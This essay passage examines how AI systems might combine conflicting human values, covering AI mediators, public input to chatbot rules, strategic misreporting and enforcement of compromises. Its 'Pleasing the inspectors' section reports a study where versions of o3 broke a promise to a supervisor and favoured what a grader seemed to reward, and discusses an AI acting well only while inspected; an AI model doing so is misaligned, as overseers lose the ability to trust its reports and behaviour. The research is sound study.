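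Asking people which value is wiser, rather than which answer they prefer, encourages them to learn from each other instead of defending a side. The two people above might agree that both values matter and that one should come first for a frightened teenager. But the graph still has the problem of voting. People can disagree about which value is wiser, their judgements can form a cycle, and an arrow doesn't show how strongly anyone feels. Klingefjord and colleagues left training an AI on such a graph to later work.

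### Who chooses the rule

A chatbot doesn't need to find a compromise for every question. Halpern and colleagues describe systems that learn each user's preferences separately, show several points of view side by side, or vary their answers in proportion to the population's views. These systems can give the parents who like museums and the parents who like zoos different weekend suggestions, though a system that always agrees with its user may reinforce what the user already thinks. They don't help when people must share a single decision, such as which of two patients gets the only available kidney.

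An AI can learn a good deal from people's judgements when everyone has to live with the same decision. Anonymous comparisons can show which answers are broadly acceptable, and linked comparisons can show roughly who wants what if the features are familiar and there are enough people. Protecting the people who would do worst leaves everyone else somewhat worse off, and the designer can calculate by how much. But even with perfect data about the five parents, the Borda count would choose the museum and a majority vote would choose the zoo, and the designer can't determine from the data which rule to use.

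At present the company that trains the AI makes that choice, often without treating it as one. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, point out that many AI systems already combine people's preferences without anyone examining whether the method is fair. An engineer changes the voting rule by picking a loss function, merging similar answers or recording only the majority's answer when annotators disagree. The manager who recruits the annotators decides who gets a vote. If 80% of the comparisons come from one country, its people get about 80% of the say, even if most of the AI's users live elsewhere.

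Wojtowicz and colleagues make these decisions visible by requiring a designer to write down everyone's weight and any floor. They acknowledge that this gives power to whoever sets the numbers, and leave open who that should be.

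## What AI mediators and public consultations have achieved

An AI mediator reads the opinions of people who disagree, drafts a statement that all of them might accept, and revises it when they object. The annotators who train a chatbot, by contrast, rarely see one another's answers and aren't asked to accept the result. AI companies have also asked members of the public what rules a chatbot should follow. Both kinds of project have produced texts that most participants endorse, but few have led to a binding decision.

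### From speed limits to the Habermas Machine

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes an early AI mediator from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The researchers recruited 3,211 people in Britain and asked them, in small groups, to write their opinions on questions such as whether to tax unhealthy food. A language model drafted 16 statements for each group. A reward model then used each person's written opinion to predict how much that person would agree with each draft. The group saw the draft with the highest average predicted agreement, which is the draft the sum rule would choose.

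One question was whether to lower speed limits. The first participant wanted some limits in built-up areas lowered and better enforced, the second wanted lower limits to reduce pollution and deaths, and the third thought the limits were mostly fine. The draft statement described the current limits as appropriate and recommended stricter enforcement near schools and teaching people how fast driving affects fuel use and pollution. The draft included the second participant's reasons but left out the lower limits they wanted.

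People preferred their favourite draft to their favourite of the other members' own opinions 65% of the time. In 41% of the discussions that began with a division, at least one draft won at least mild agreement from everyone. When the researchers secretly left people's opinions out of a draft, those people rated their agreement with it about half a point lower on a seven-point scale, so the model wasn't just writing things that anyone would like. Choosing drafts by the product rule or the minimum rule instead of the sum rule made no reliable difference to the ratings.

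Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, turned this into a system they called the Habermas Machine. The name refers to the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will come to agree. It works like this:

1. Each member of a group, usually of five, privately writes a short opinion.
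2. A language model drafts 16 group statements.
3. A reward model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a simulated election picks a winner. The system repeats this to produce several finalists.
4. The members rank the finalists themselves, then write criticisms of the one that comes top.
5. The system uses the criticisms to produce new statements. The members rank these, then choose between the old winner and the new one.

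The elections use the Schulze method, which picks the draft that would beat every other in a head-to-head vote, if there is one. Near-copies of a draft can't split its vote. The method also needs only rankings, so nobody has to compare how strongly two people feel. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) add in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that a system that compared strength of feeling might reward people for exaggerating.

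### What the experiments found

The experiments took place in 2023, with 5,734 people in Britain and a language model that is now several generations old. In 75 groups of six, one member chosen at random acted as mediator, with some training and the promise of a bonus for writing the preferred statement. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest margin over amateurs. This experiment left out the round of criticism, so it compared only first drafts. The machine's statements were longer, at 126 words to 105, but people still endorsed them more after the researchers adjusted for length. The machine wrote a statement in seconds, while the human mediators took minutes.

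The criticisms improved the statements. In the main experiments, people chose the revised statement over the original 64–68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because it came last, so the researchers compared it with statements from a version of the machine that never saw the criticisms. People ranked the statements that used the criticisms higher.

People also rated their own position on each question before and after the discussions. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group split three to two scores 20 and a group split four to one scores 60. The average score rose by about 8 points. One person switching to the larger side adds 40 points, so the rise is equivalent to one person switching in every five discussions. Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their groups did not move closer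 to agreement.

The convergence may be due more to having a mediator than to the mediator being an AI. When a group preferred the human mediator's statement, its members converged by a similar amount.

The 8-point rise is evidence of persuasion rather than compromise, because it measures changes in people's own positions. People reported no change in their view after 60% of the discussions and a move towards the group's view after 30%. But after two thirds of the discussions, they said the group's statement expressed their current view better than the paragraph they had written. Some of the machine's success may therefore have come from putting people's existing views into better words.

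The researchers repeated the exercise with 200 people who matched the British population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and social class. Over three weekly sessions, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier to seek asylum rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit didn't change. Participants heard no experts, unlike those in Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, and *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the machine does not inform its users. The researchers measured opinions straight after the discussions, and similar changes in Dallas had mostly faded ten months later.

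### What happened to minorities

A mediator could win high average approval by favouring the majority. To check for this, Tessler and colleagues used software to place each opinion and each group statement on a line between "disagree" and "agree", then estimated from these positions how much each side had influenced the statement. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average. They had 29% of the influence on the first statements, which rose to 36% on the revised ones, probably because they had more to criticise.

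On balance, minorities gained influence over the text but lost members. The majority grew in 29–32% of the discussions that began with a disagreement, while the minority grew in 20–26%. Groups that saw more statements on the majority's side were no more likely to move towards the majority, so repetition alone doesn't seem to explain the shift.

### Common ground in wartime

Negotiating during a war is much harder than discussing prison policy with strangers for an hour. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a project with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024. Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel first held separate online dialogues to build enough trust for a joint one.

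Participants wrote statements and voted on some of one another's, and software estimated how they would have voted on the rest. The organisers looked for statements with high support in every group, mainly by ranking each statement according to its support in the group that liked it least. This applies the minimum rule to groups instead of individuals. A language model merged the selected statements into a few clear ones, which native speakers corrected and representatives of each side reviewed. Everyone then voted on the final wording, with no AI involved in the count.

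At least 84% of every group supported each published statement. Five demands to world leaders won at least 90% support, and the top demand in all three groups was an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages.

A small group of Israelis and Palestinians solved one of the hardest problems without the AI. The Israeli Jewish participants had said they would not accept any justification of the attack of 7 October 2023. When the group met to review the results, some worried that this would stop anyone from discussing why the attack happened. The group agreed to distinguish justifying the attack, which means claiming that it was morally right, from explaining what caused it.

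Konya and colleagues call their work a case study, not research. They had no comparison group, they published only some of the results, and peacebuilders are not typical of either society. The project mostly found agreement that already existed, so it is not strong evidence of compromise or persuasion. But when it began, many people doubted that even peacebuilders could hold a constructive joint dialogue.

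### Several statements instead of one

A single statement is useful when a group has to take a joint position, but a parliament that wants to know what the public thinks may learn more from several. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) develops a way to write a short list of statements that represents a population in proportion to its views.

Suppose five statements have to represent 100 people. Each statement represents 20 people, and any 20 who share a view are entitled to one. The list fails if 20 people would all give some missing statement at least, say, 6 out of 7, but all rate the statements they were assigned below 6. To avoid this, a language model looks for the statement that 20 people would like most, judged by the lowest rating among the 20. That statement is assigned to those 20 people, and the model repeats the search for the other 80.

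Fish and colleagues prove that this procedure always produces a fair list, in the sense just described, if the language model predicts everyone's ratings perfectly and always finds the best statement. No real model does either, so the proof does not guarantee a fair list in practice.

In a trial, 100 Americans wrote their views on abortion and the system produced five statements. The researchers then surveyed another 100 Americans and matched them to the statements in equal groups. Of these, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. This is impressive because they had not contributed to the statements and abortion is one of the most divisive questions in American politics. A follow-up with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), presents a more practical version built on a newer language model.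 Its weakest step is writing new statements, so it chooses from many candidates each time.

The method involves no compromise or persuasion, because nobody has to accept anyone else's statement. Parliament would understand the disagreement better but would still have to settle it. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that such tools build in a particular idea of what it means to represent people. For example, the Habermas Machine is designed to find one text that most of a group can endorse, while generative social choice gives each large enough group its own statement.

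### Asking the public to write an AI's rules

Three projects have tried to base a chatbot's behaviour on public input.

| Project | Who took part | How the organisers combined the answers | What changed | Who had the final say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI (2023) | About 1,000 Americans | People voted on one another's proposed rules, and the organisers kept those with broad support | Anthropic trained an experimental model on the rules | Anthropic |
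| Moral graph (2024) | 500 Americans | People judged which of two values was wiser in a given situation | No model | The researchers |
| Collective alignment (2025) | More than 1,000 people worldwide | OpenAI compared people's rankings of answers with its existing rules | OpenAI reworded some of its rules | OpenAI |

Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, trains its models partly with a "constitution", a list of written principles that a model uses to judge its own answers. For Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, gathered principles from the public through Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements and software groups voters with similar opinions. A model trained on the public's principles did about as well on language and mathematics tests as one trained on Anthropic's own, and showed less bias on a test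 of social stereotypes. Anthropic later added one of the public's ideas, respect for disability rights, to the constitution it used for its products.

Klingefjord and colleagues criticise the rules from this process as vague. Two of them were that the AI should be fun and that it should always do the right thing. People with opposite politics can support the second rule because it doesn't define the right thing. Proposals that divided the voters, such as putting individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, dropped out, so the process found existing agreement but didn't resolve conflicts. Edelman and colleagues warn that vague principles also need constant patching as new cases arise.

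In the moral graph trial, participants discussed three deliberately divisive situations. Afterwards, 89% felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if others had not chosen their value as the wisest. On advice about abortion, values from women who had sought such advice often ranked highest, although nobody had labelled them experts. When participants came to see someone else's value as wiser than their own, this was closer to persuasion than to compromise. The trial did not train a model on the graph, so it can't show whether people would be as happy with a chatbot that followed it.

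In OpenAI's project, participants compared possible answers to sensitive questions and explained their choices. OpenAI then checked whether its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, favoured the same answers. It mostly did. Where it didn't, OpenAI adopted some changes and postponed or rejected others. The public therefore advised on rules the company had already written.

Other companies have used longer discussions. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) describes a 2023 event about generative AI that Meta ran on Stanford's online deliberation platform, and *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) lists a 2026 summary of an "Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents". These forums give people more time to learn about the issues, but companies can still ignore their advice.

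### Does agreeable wording hide the conflict?

Neuman warns in *Justice After Identity* (2026) that language models may write "polished reconciliations where genuine disagreement remains". If so, people may accept a statement because each reads it differently.

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this worry. It calls a rule ambiguous if people disagree about which cases the rule allows. For example, "students cannot use AI for their homework" is ambiguous if people disagree about whether a student may have an AI quiz her before an exam. The researchers used language models to play people with different backgrounds, and scored statements from the Habermas Machine and four public discussions on Polis for ambiguity. If ambiguity helped people agree, the more ambiguous statements should have won more support from people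 who otherwise disagree.

In the Polis discussions, ambiguous statements won no more support from both sides than clearer ones. Among the Habermas Machine's statements, the more ambiguous ones got fewer answers of strong agreement and more mild or neutral answers, while disagreement hardly changed. Vagueness seems to have made supporters less enthusiastic without persuading opponents.

This is good evidence against the idea that AI mediators succeed mainly by being vague, but the study is correlational, and the simulated people's scores correlated only moderately (0.48) with real people's in the one area where the researchers checked. A clear statement can also leave a conflict unresolved. The text about speed limits is fairly clear, but the person who wanted lower limits still didn't get them.

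### From a statement to an action

Even a clear statement may not settle what to do. Three quarters of the British panel wanted fewer people in prison, but they might have disagreed completely about whom to release. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues reply that the machine's statements are meant as proposals for people to revise or reject, not as binding policy. A statement could also record that a group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which would give later negotiators less to argue about.

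This is a fair reply, though it makes the achievement smaller. People give up nothing by supporting a statement until somebody acts on it. Tessler and colleagues leave open whether people would take part in good faith if real political decisions depended on the result. Someone who understood the system might misstate their opinion to pull the draft their way. Still, one of the Polis discussions that Dong and colleagues studied, about ride-hailing apps in Taiwan, contributed to later legislation.

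Some critics object to seeking agreement at all. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises the critic Volpe's argument that Habermas never thought deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. Tessler and colleagues answer that people may endorse a statement as the fair result of a discussion while still disagreeing with parts of it. Such a statement would be a compromise, but the experiments didn't ask people whether they endorsed statements for this reason.

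### Who writes the drafts

An AI that writes all the options may have even more power than a chair who chooses the order of the votes, because people can't vote for a draft they never see. A language model also generated the questions, and the researchers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. This was sensible, but it probably excluded some of the disputes in which people most need a mediator.

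Palomo Hernández, another critic discussed in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, argues that the system's training data, voting rule and goal all reflect a view of what deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues largely agree, but reply that the voting rule is at least visible and that designers could change it to give minorities more weight. They also suggest showing people the system's predictions of their votes so they can correct mistakes, and checking that the drafts cover the range of opinions in the group. Most of these safeguards are still proposals. Konya and colleagues did hold a final vote, which lets people reject a bad draft but doesn't show them better drafts that could have been written.

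*Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic life. Users of the Habermas Machine never talk to one another. Tessler and colleagues accept that users may miss out on trust and empathy as a result, but point out that people may be more honest in private.

### Who is missing

The British panel supported easier asylum, but most of the people who would apply for it live outside Britain and had no say. Even a perfectly representative sample of a country can leave out the people its decisions affect most. A voluntary process may also attract people who already like AI. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if an AI would help to run it, and AI sceptics were the most reluctant.

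Tessler and colleagues reply that cheap mediation could include far more of the people affected. They tested groups of no more than five, and admit that a statement for a thousand people might be short and bland. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in two further rounds. Participants could check the text at every stage, but small errors could still build up. If each of the three rounds cut a minority's influence by a fifth, about half would remain.

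Deliberating in a large group also takes a lot of reading. *Habermolt* (2026) presents a system in which each person sends an AI representative to deliberate for them, because people have limited time and attention. A representative would have to predict how its owner would respond to arguments the owner has never heard. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) gives reason to doubt that current systems can do this. The study used simulated citizens built from the survey records of real people who took part in a 2017 South Korean deliberation about two nuclear reactors. The simulated citizens reproduced neither the participants' initial opinions nor the way those opinions changed, and letting the simulated citizens debate did not consistently bring the results closer to the real ones.

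## Could an AI be trusted to put a compromise into effect?

Suppose people have agreed on a rule for combining their values, and an AI has learned those values well enough to apply it. Even a good compromise can still fail in practice, because people who know that an AI will act on their answers have a reason to change them.

### Why people would lie to it

Suppose Ann and Ben share a garden, and an AI decides what to plant by adding up their points. Ann gets points only from flowers and Ben only from vegetables, at one point per square metre.

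| Plan | Ann, honestly | Ben | Total | Ann's false report | Total with the false report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m² of flowers, 50 m² of vegetables | 50 | 50 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| 75 m² of flowers | 75 | 0 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

If both are honest, the AI chooses the mixed garden. But Ann can claim to hate vegetables as much as she loves flowers, so that she seems to lose a point for each square metre of them. The AI then plants only flowers, and Ann gains 25 points while Ben loses 50.

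The example is scaled up from one in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025), which proves that existing ways of training an AI on several people's feedback reward such lies. The minimum rule is vulnerable to them too. If Ben got half a point from each square metre of either crop, that rule would also choose the mixed garden when Ann was honest and the flowers when she lied.

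One liar can do far more damage than this. In another of their examples, everybody wants the same option except one person, who slightly prefers an alternative with a feature that nobody cares about, such as a blue roof. That person claims to want a blue roof as badly as all the others together want their option, so the AI chooses the alternative. The others lose nearly everything for a tiny gain to the liar. A limit on how much one person's report can count would prevent this, but it might not stop Ann, who never claims more than a point per square metre.

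A method can be designed so that nobody ever gains by lying, but Kleine Buening and colleagues show that its results can fall far short of the best total benefit. Their proof builds on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem about voting. Suppose ten people each have a different favourite option, worth 1 point to them and almost nothing to anyone else. They all have the same second choice, worth 0.99 points to each. Drawing one ballot from a hat and adopting its first choice gives nobody a reason to lie, but it would produce a total of about 1 point, compared with 9.9 for the shared second choice. With k people, every method that gives nobody a reason to lie will in some cases achieve no more than about 1/k of the best total.

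They therefore propose a method that removes most of the incentive to lie. The AI estimates how much weight each person gives to each feature of its decisions, then uses the median weight. Suppose five residents give street lighting weights of −2, −1, 1, 3 and 8. The median is 1, so the AI provides lights. As with the school governors' start times, exaggerating doesn't help, because the median would still be 1 if the keenest resident claimed 800. The AI has to estimate these weights from a limited number of comparisons, which leaves a small incentive to lie. Quadrupling the number of comparisons per person roughly halves the most that anyone could gain by lying.

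The guarantee requires the AI to be able to adjust each feature without affecting the others, which isn't true of Ann and Ben's garden. The median also ignores how strongly people feel. If 60% of residents mildly want street lights and the other 40% can't sleep with them on, the median favours the lights. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that their method approaches the highest possible total as more people take part, but this depends on the median weight coming close to the average, which wouldn't happen in a town as lopsided as this one.

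How much people would lie depends on what they stand to gain. A contractor who rates a chatbot's jokes has little reason to lie. But if a political party knew that an AI would set taxes based on people's answers, it could tell its supporters what to say.

### Bets that somebody loses

Honest people may still disagree about facts. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) show that such disagreement has a surprising effect on an AI that serves more than one person. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets 20 points from half the cake, 30 from all of it and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

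If the robot cuts the cake in half, Alice and Bob each get 20 points. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 points. Both therefore prefer this arrangement, which amounts to a bet.

A robot that added up their utilities with fixed weights could not offer them this deal. Critch and Russell prove that a robot must do two things to ensure that no other plan would be a Pareto improvement by its owners' own expectations. It must judge how well each plan serves Alice by Alice's beliefs, and how well it serves Bob by Bob's. It must also multiply each owner's weight by the probability that owner gave to what the robot has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, a red cake changes the ratio of their weights to 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1, and Alice gets the whole cake. If they had shared the same beliefs,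 the ratio would never have changed, and the robot would have followed Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum.

Small differences in belief can lead to a large difference in weight. Suppose the robot runs a farm, and Alice puts the chance of rain on any day at 60% while Bob puts it at 40%. If it rains on 60 of the next 100 days, Alice's weight grows to 1.5²⁰ (about 3,300) times Bob's. The robot will then do almost exactly what Alice wants, even in matters that have nothing to do with rain.

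By that time Bob would be better off without the deal. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such contracts help only if the parties are willing to uphold them after the bets are settled. Bob might accept losing a cake, but a country that lost its say over a shared AI because it misjudged the economy would have a strong reason to pull out. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worries that two nations may turn down a shared AI if they don't find it attractive enough and race to build rival ones instead, which would leave each with less time to make its own safe. Limiting how far the weights can move would make a deal easier to keep, but also less attractive to sign.

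I doubt that the bet is a better compromise than cutting the cake in half. The bet produces 30 points in total whatever colour the cake is, while halving the cake produces 40. Alice and Bob accept the bet only because their beliefs conflict, as the two duellists' did, and Mongin would give that kind of agreement no weight. The theorem also assumes that each owner knows what the other believes and still isn't persuaded. If the owners could compare their evidence first, they might agree about the colour and have no reason to bet.

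### People who never agreed

Bob accepted the bet, but a lasting compromise also binds people who had no part in it. When Irish voters removed the abortion ban in 2018, nobody under 50 had been old enough to vote on it in 1983. If an AI had faithfully applied the 1983 settlement, with no way to amend it, the ban would still be in force.

Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, because people in the past accepted serious injustices and we may be making similar mistakes. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and concluded that alignment is best understood as an ongoing process between people and machines. On that view, engineers can't finish aligning an AI by loading a set of values into it once.

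But regular updates create another problem, because AI systems may also shape people's values, as McKinlay and colleagues note. Suppose an AI has to find Maya and Tom the school with the highest total score. Park Road with a lift scores 14, but if the AI talked Tom into caring about exam results as much as Maya does, Hillcrest might score 20. By the sum rule, changing Tom's mind would then be a greater success than finding the best compromise.

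Judging the AI by Tom's new values would reward it for persuading him to adopt them. Using the values he had at the start would remove this incentive, but it would also ignore any good reasons he had since found for changing his mind. A partial answer is to let people revise the compromise at fixed intervals, after discussions that the AI doesn't run. This would be hard to arrange if people got most of their news and advice from the same AI.

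### Pleasing the inspectors

Inspectors would presumably check that the AI was applying the compromise, and training it on their approval might teach it to please whoever was inspecting it. If the inspectors reward exactly what the public agreed to, an AI trying to win their approval behaves just like one trying to carry out the compromise.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe a case where doing what was asked seemed to conflict with earning a reward. They asked a version of OpenAI's o3 model for a random odd number, but a stray piece of data in the request suggested that a grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers, would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4.

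The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, picked that example by hand, but their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, also describes a systematic test. They made two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other's, the roles are reversed. The documents describe what each party wants but never show an AI acting on it, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

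The researchers gave a programming task to two versions of o3, one from early in its training and one from late in the same training run. Each version had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed that tool to finish the job.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewarded honesty |
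|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke the promise at a similarly high rate before it saw any documents. Telling it that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty made little difference as long as the grader favored finishing the task. When the grader seemed to favor honesty, the model nearly always kept the promise.

Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern in a test where the model was under pressure to falsify reports. They also tested harmless questions of style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Over four stages of training, the grader's wishes gained influence relative to what users and OpenAI's leadership wanted and what an invented European law required. The influence of the other three relative to one another changed much less.

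This is good evidence that training can make a model more sensitive to what its grader wants, but it comes from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks. The versions of o3 had no safety training, so the results don't show how the released model behaves. Training on invented documents may also have changed the copies in ways the researchers didn't intend.

Even so, the findings make passing an inspection a weaker reason to trust an AI. Suppose an AI allocates kidneys under a compromise that protects the patients who would otherwise do worst. If it mainly aims to get a good report, it may protect them only while inspectors are measuring how they fare. Punishing it for a lapse might teach it only what inspectors look for. It might also recognise when its motives are being tested. One model in the study reasoned that it should side with users because the test's graders would reward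 that.

### What would give it the right to decide

Suppose the kidney AI were completely reliable and could save 100 more lives a year if it departed from the rule parliament passed. Some people would say the extra lives saved justify doing so, and that anyone who insists on a vote first is letting patients die for the sake of procedure.

Gabriel argues against building AI around a moral theory just because somebody believes it is true. No existing moral theory is likely to capture the whole truth, since each either gives answers that seem badly wrong in some cases or leaves too much open. Even people who had found the true theory couldn't expect to convince everyone else by evidence and argument. If they built a powerful AI around it anyway, they would impose their values on others, which could end in domination. Gabriel therefore thinks the task is to find principles that people can accept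 as fair even while they disagree about morality.

One possible source of such principles is human rights, which have supporters in many traditions. But rights not to be harmed leave most of an AI's choices open, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance and have less support. Another approach, which Gabriel takes from Rawls, is to ask what people would choose if they didn't know their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel suggests they would want AI to be safe, would probably want some human control over it, and might oppose large gaps between those who gain from it and those who lose. A third possibility is voting. The other approaches can justify a principle that no one has agreed to, but a vote shows that people have actually endorsed it, which helps to make it binding.

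Agreement on principles may be superficial. Gabriel cites a survey of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, which converged on five principles, including transparency and fairness. But people who want a fair AI may disagree about whether fairness covers only how the AI makes decisions or also who benefits. Companies and other private bodies wrote the largest share of the guidelines, and few came from Africa, Central Asia, or South and Central America.

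The kidney example seems to favour the AI because nearly everyone wants to save more lives. In such a case, parliament would probably change the rule if asked, though asking would cause a delay. The claim that better outcomes justify themselves is much more dangerous when people disagree about what is better. Both sides in Ireland thought their own abortion law would produce the better outcome, so either could have used the claim to justify imposing it.

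But Gabriel's approach isn't neutral either. It assumes that people are free and equal, which supporters of a caste system, for example, would reject. Gabriel acknowledges that a fair vote can also approve something cruel, and would limit what an AI may do to people even where most of a society supports harming them.

### Leaving, appealing and holding power

A reliable AI could solve some of the problems that stop people from making deals. It could check, for example, that Paul was keeping his promise to Victoria not to eat meat. The same ability is alarming when people haven't chosen the deal. People who oppose an unjust law have often relied on gaps in human enforcement, such as police officers looking the other way and juries refusing to convict, and an AI might leave no such gaps.

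The right to leave would protect people from the worst compromises, because an arrangement that anyone can leave has to offer each person at least as much as they would get outside it. But a rich region could threaten to leave unless the AI gave it better terms, while a poor one might have nowhere to go. And if the AI also controlled the food, money or electricity that people needed outside the arrangement, the right to leave would protect them very little.

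People who stay need a way to appeal the AI's decisions. If the AI or the company that trained it hears the appeals, it is unlikely to uncover a fault the two share. An independent court would need the AI's records, enough expertise to understand them and the power to overrule the AI. If its judges nearly always followed the AI's advice, people would still have no real way to appeal.

A permanent AI would also give the losing side less reason to accept defeat. People usually accept losing partly because they might do better next time, but they couldn't expect that if they could never replace the AI.

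Somebody might be able to replace or alter the AI. Whoever can change its weights, choose its inspectors or switch it off has power over everyone who depends on it. Requiring several institutions to approve any change would spread that power, but it would also let any one of them block a repair.

### More than one compromise

Some writers would avoid putting one system in charge of everyone. The AI researcher Joel Leibo and colleagues argued in 2025 that designers should stop assuming that rational people would eventually agree on a single ethics. They proposed that many AI systems should each follow the norms of the community they serve, adapt as those norms change, and answer to several overlapping authorities. An AI moderating a comedy forum could then allow jokes that another AI would remove from a support group for bereaved people.

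Engineers already have some of the tools. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that train separate reward models for different groups of people, or estimate one person's preferences by comparing a few of their choices with other people's. Mistakes would also do less damage, since a bad rule in one community needn't spread to the rest, and people could see how a rule worked elsewhere before adopting it.

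Leibo and colleagues' approach has the same weaknesses as federalism. A community's norms may be cruel to some of its members, and communities affect one another. Gabriel raises both problems and adds that advanced AI may be hard to divide by country, much as the internet has kept a common design despite governments' efforts to shape it locally. Local norms can't determine how much a factory may pollute a river that flows through three countries, so the approach would reduce the number of questions that need a common answer, but some would remain.

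Roman Yampolskiy has proposed a more radical separation, in which an AI gives each person a simulated world fitted to their values, so nobody has to merge their values with anyone else's. This would suit Asha, who wants permanent bliss, and Ben, who wants endless successful projects, if each cared only about their own life.

Many people care about others too. Maya and Tom both want to bring up Lena, and a simulated daughter would be a poor substitute for her. The prude in Sen's example would still object to what his neighbour was reading in a separate simulated world. If simulated inhabitants could suffer, there would also have to be rules about what a person may do to them. The worlds would all run on real computers, so people would still have to compromise over how to share the electricity and who should guard the machines.

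### What each view would ask for

People who think human values can't be shown to agree would be wary of an AI that claimed to act for humanity. They could accept one that applied a written compromise between named parties, if outsiders could check its decisions against the text and the parties could cancel it. Miller would also want to know who was not among the named parties.

Someone who expects people's values to converge has a different reason for caution, because a compromise might preserve today's mistakes. Yudkowsky's approach would favour an AI that acted on what people would want after reflection. Until someone can test predictions of those wishes, a supporter of this view could accept a temporary compromise that leaves people free to change their minds.

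Hanson and Grace would be more comfortable with an AI that did a limited job under the law, such as enforcing contracts or refereeing trades. It would need rivals, so that customers could go elsewhere, and courts would need to be able to punish its owners. Hanson and Grace wouldn't need to know the AI's values as long as it couldn't escape those controls. Grace thinks its values would matter most if it could.

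A utilitarian would compare the AI with the governments and markets it would replace, and could accept much lying, error and resentment if total welfare still rose. That calculation has to include the small chance of an irreversible disaster. It also requires evidence that the AI is pursuing people's welfare and would keep doing so when nobody was evaluating it.
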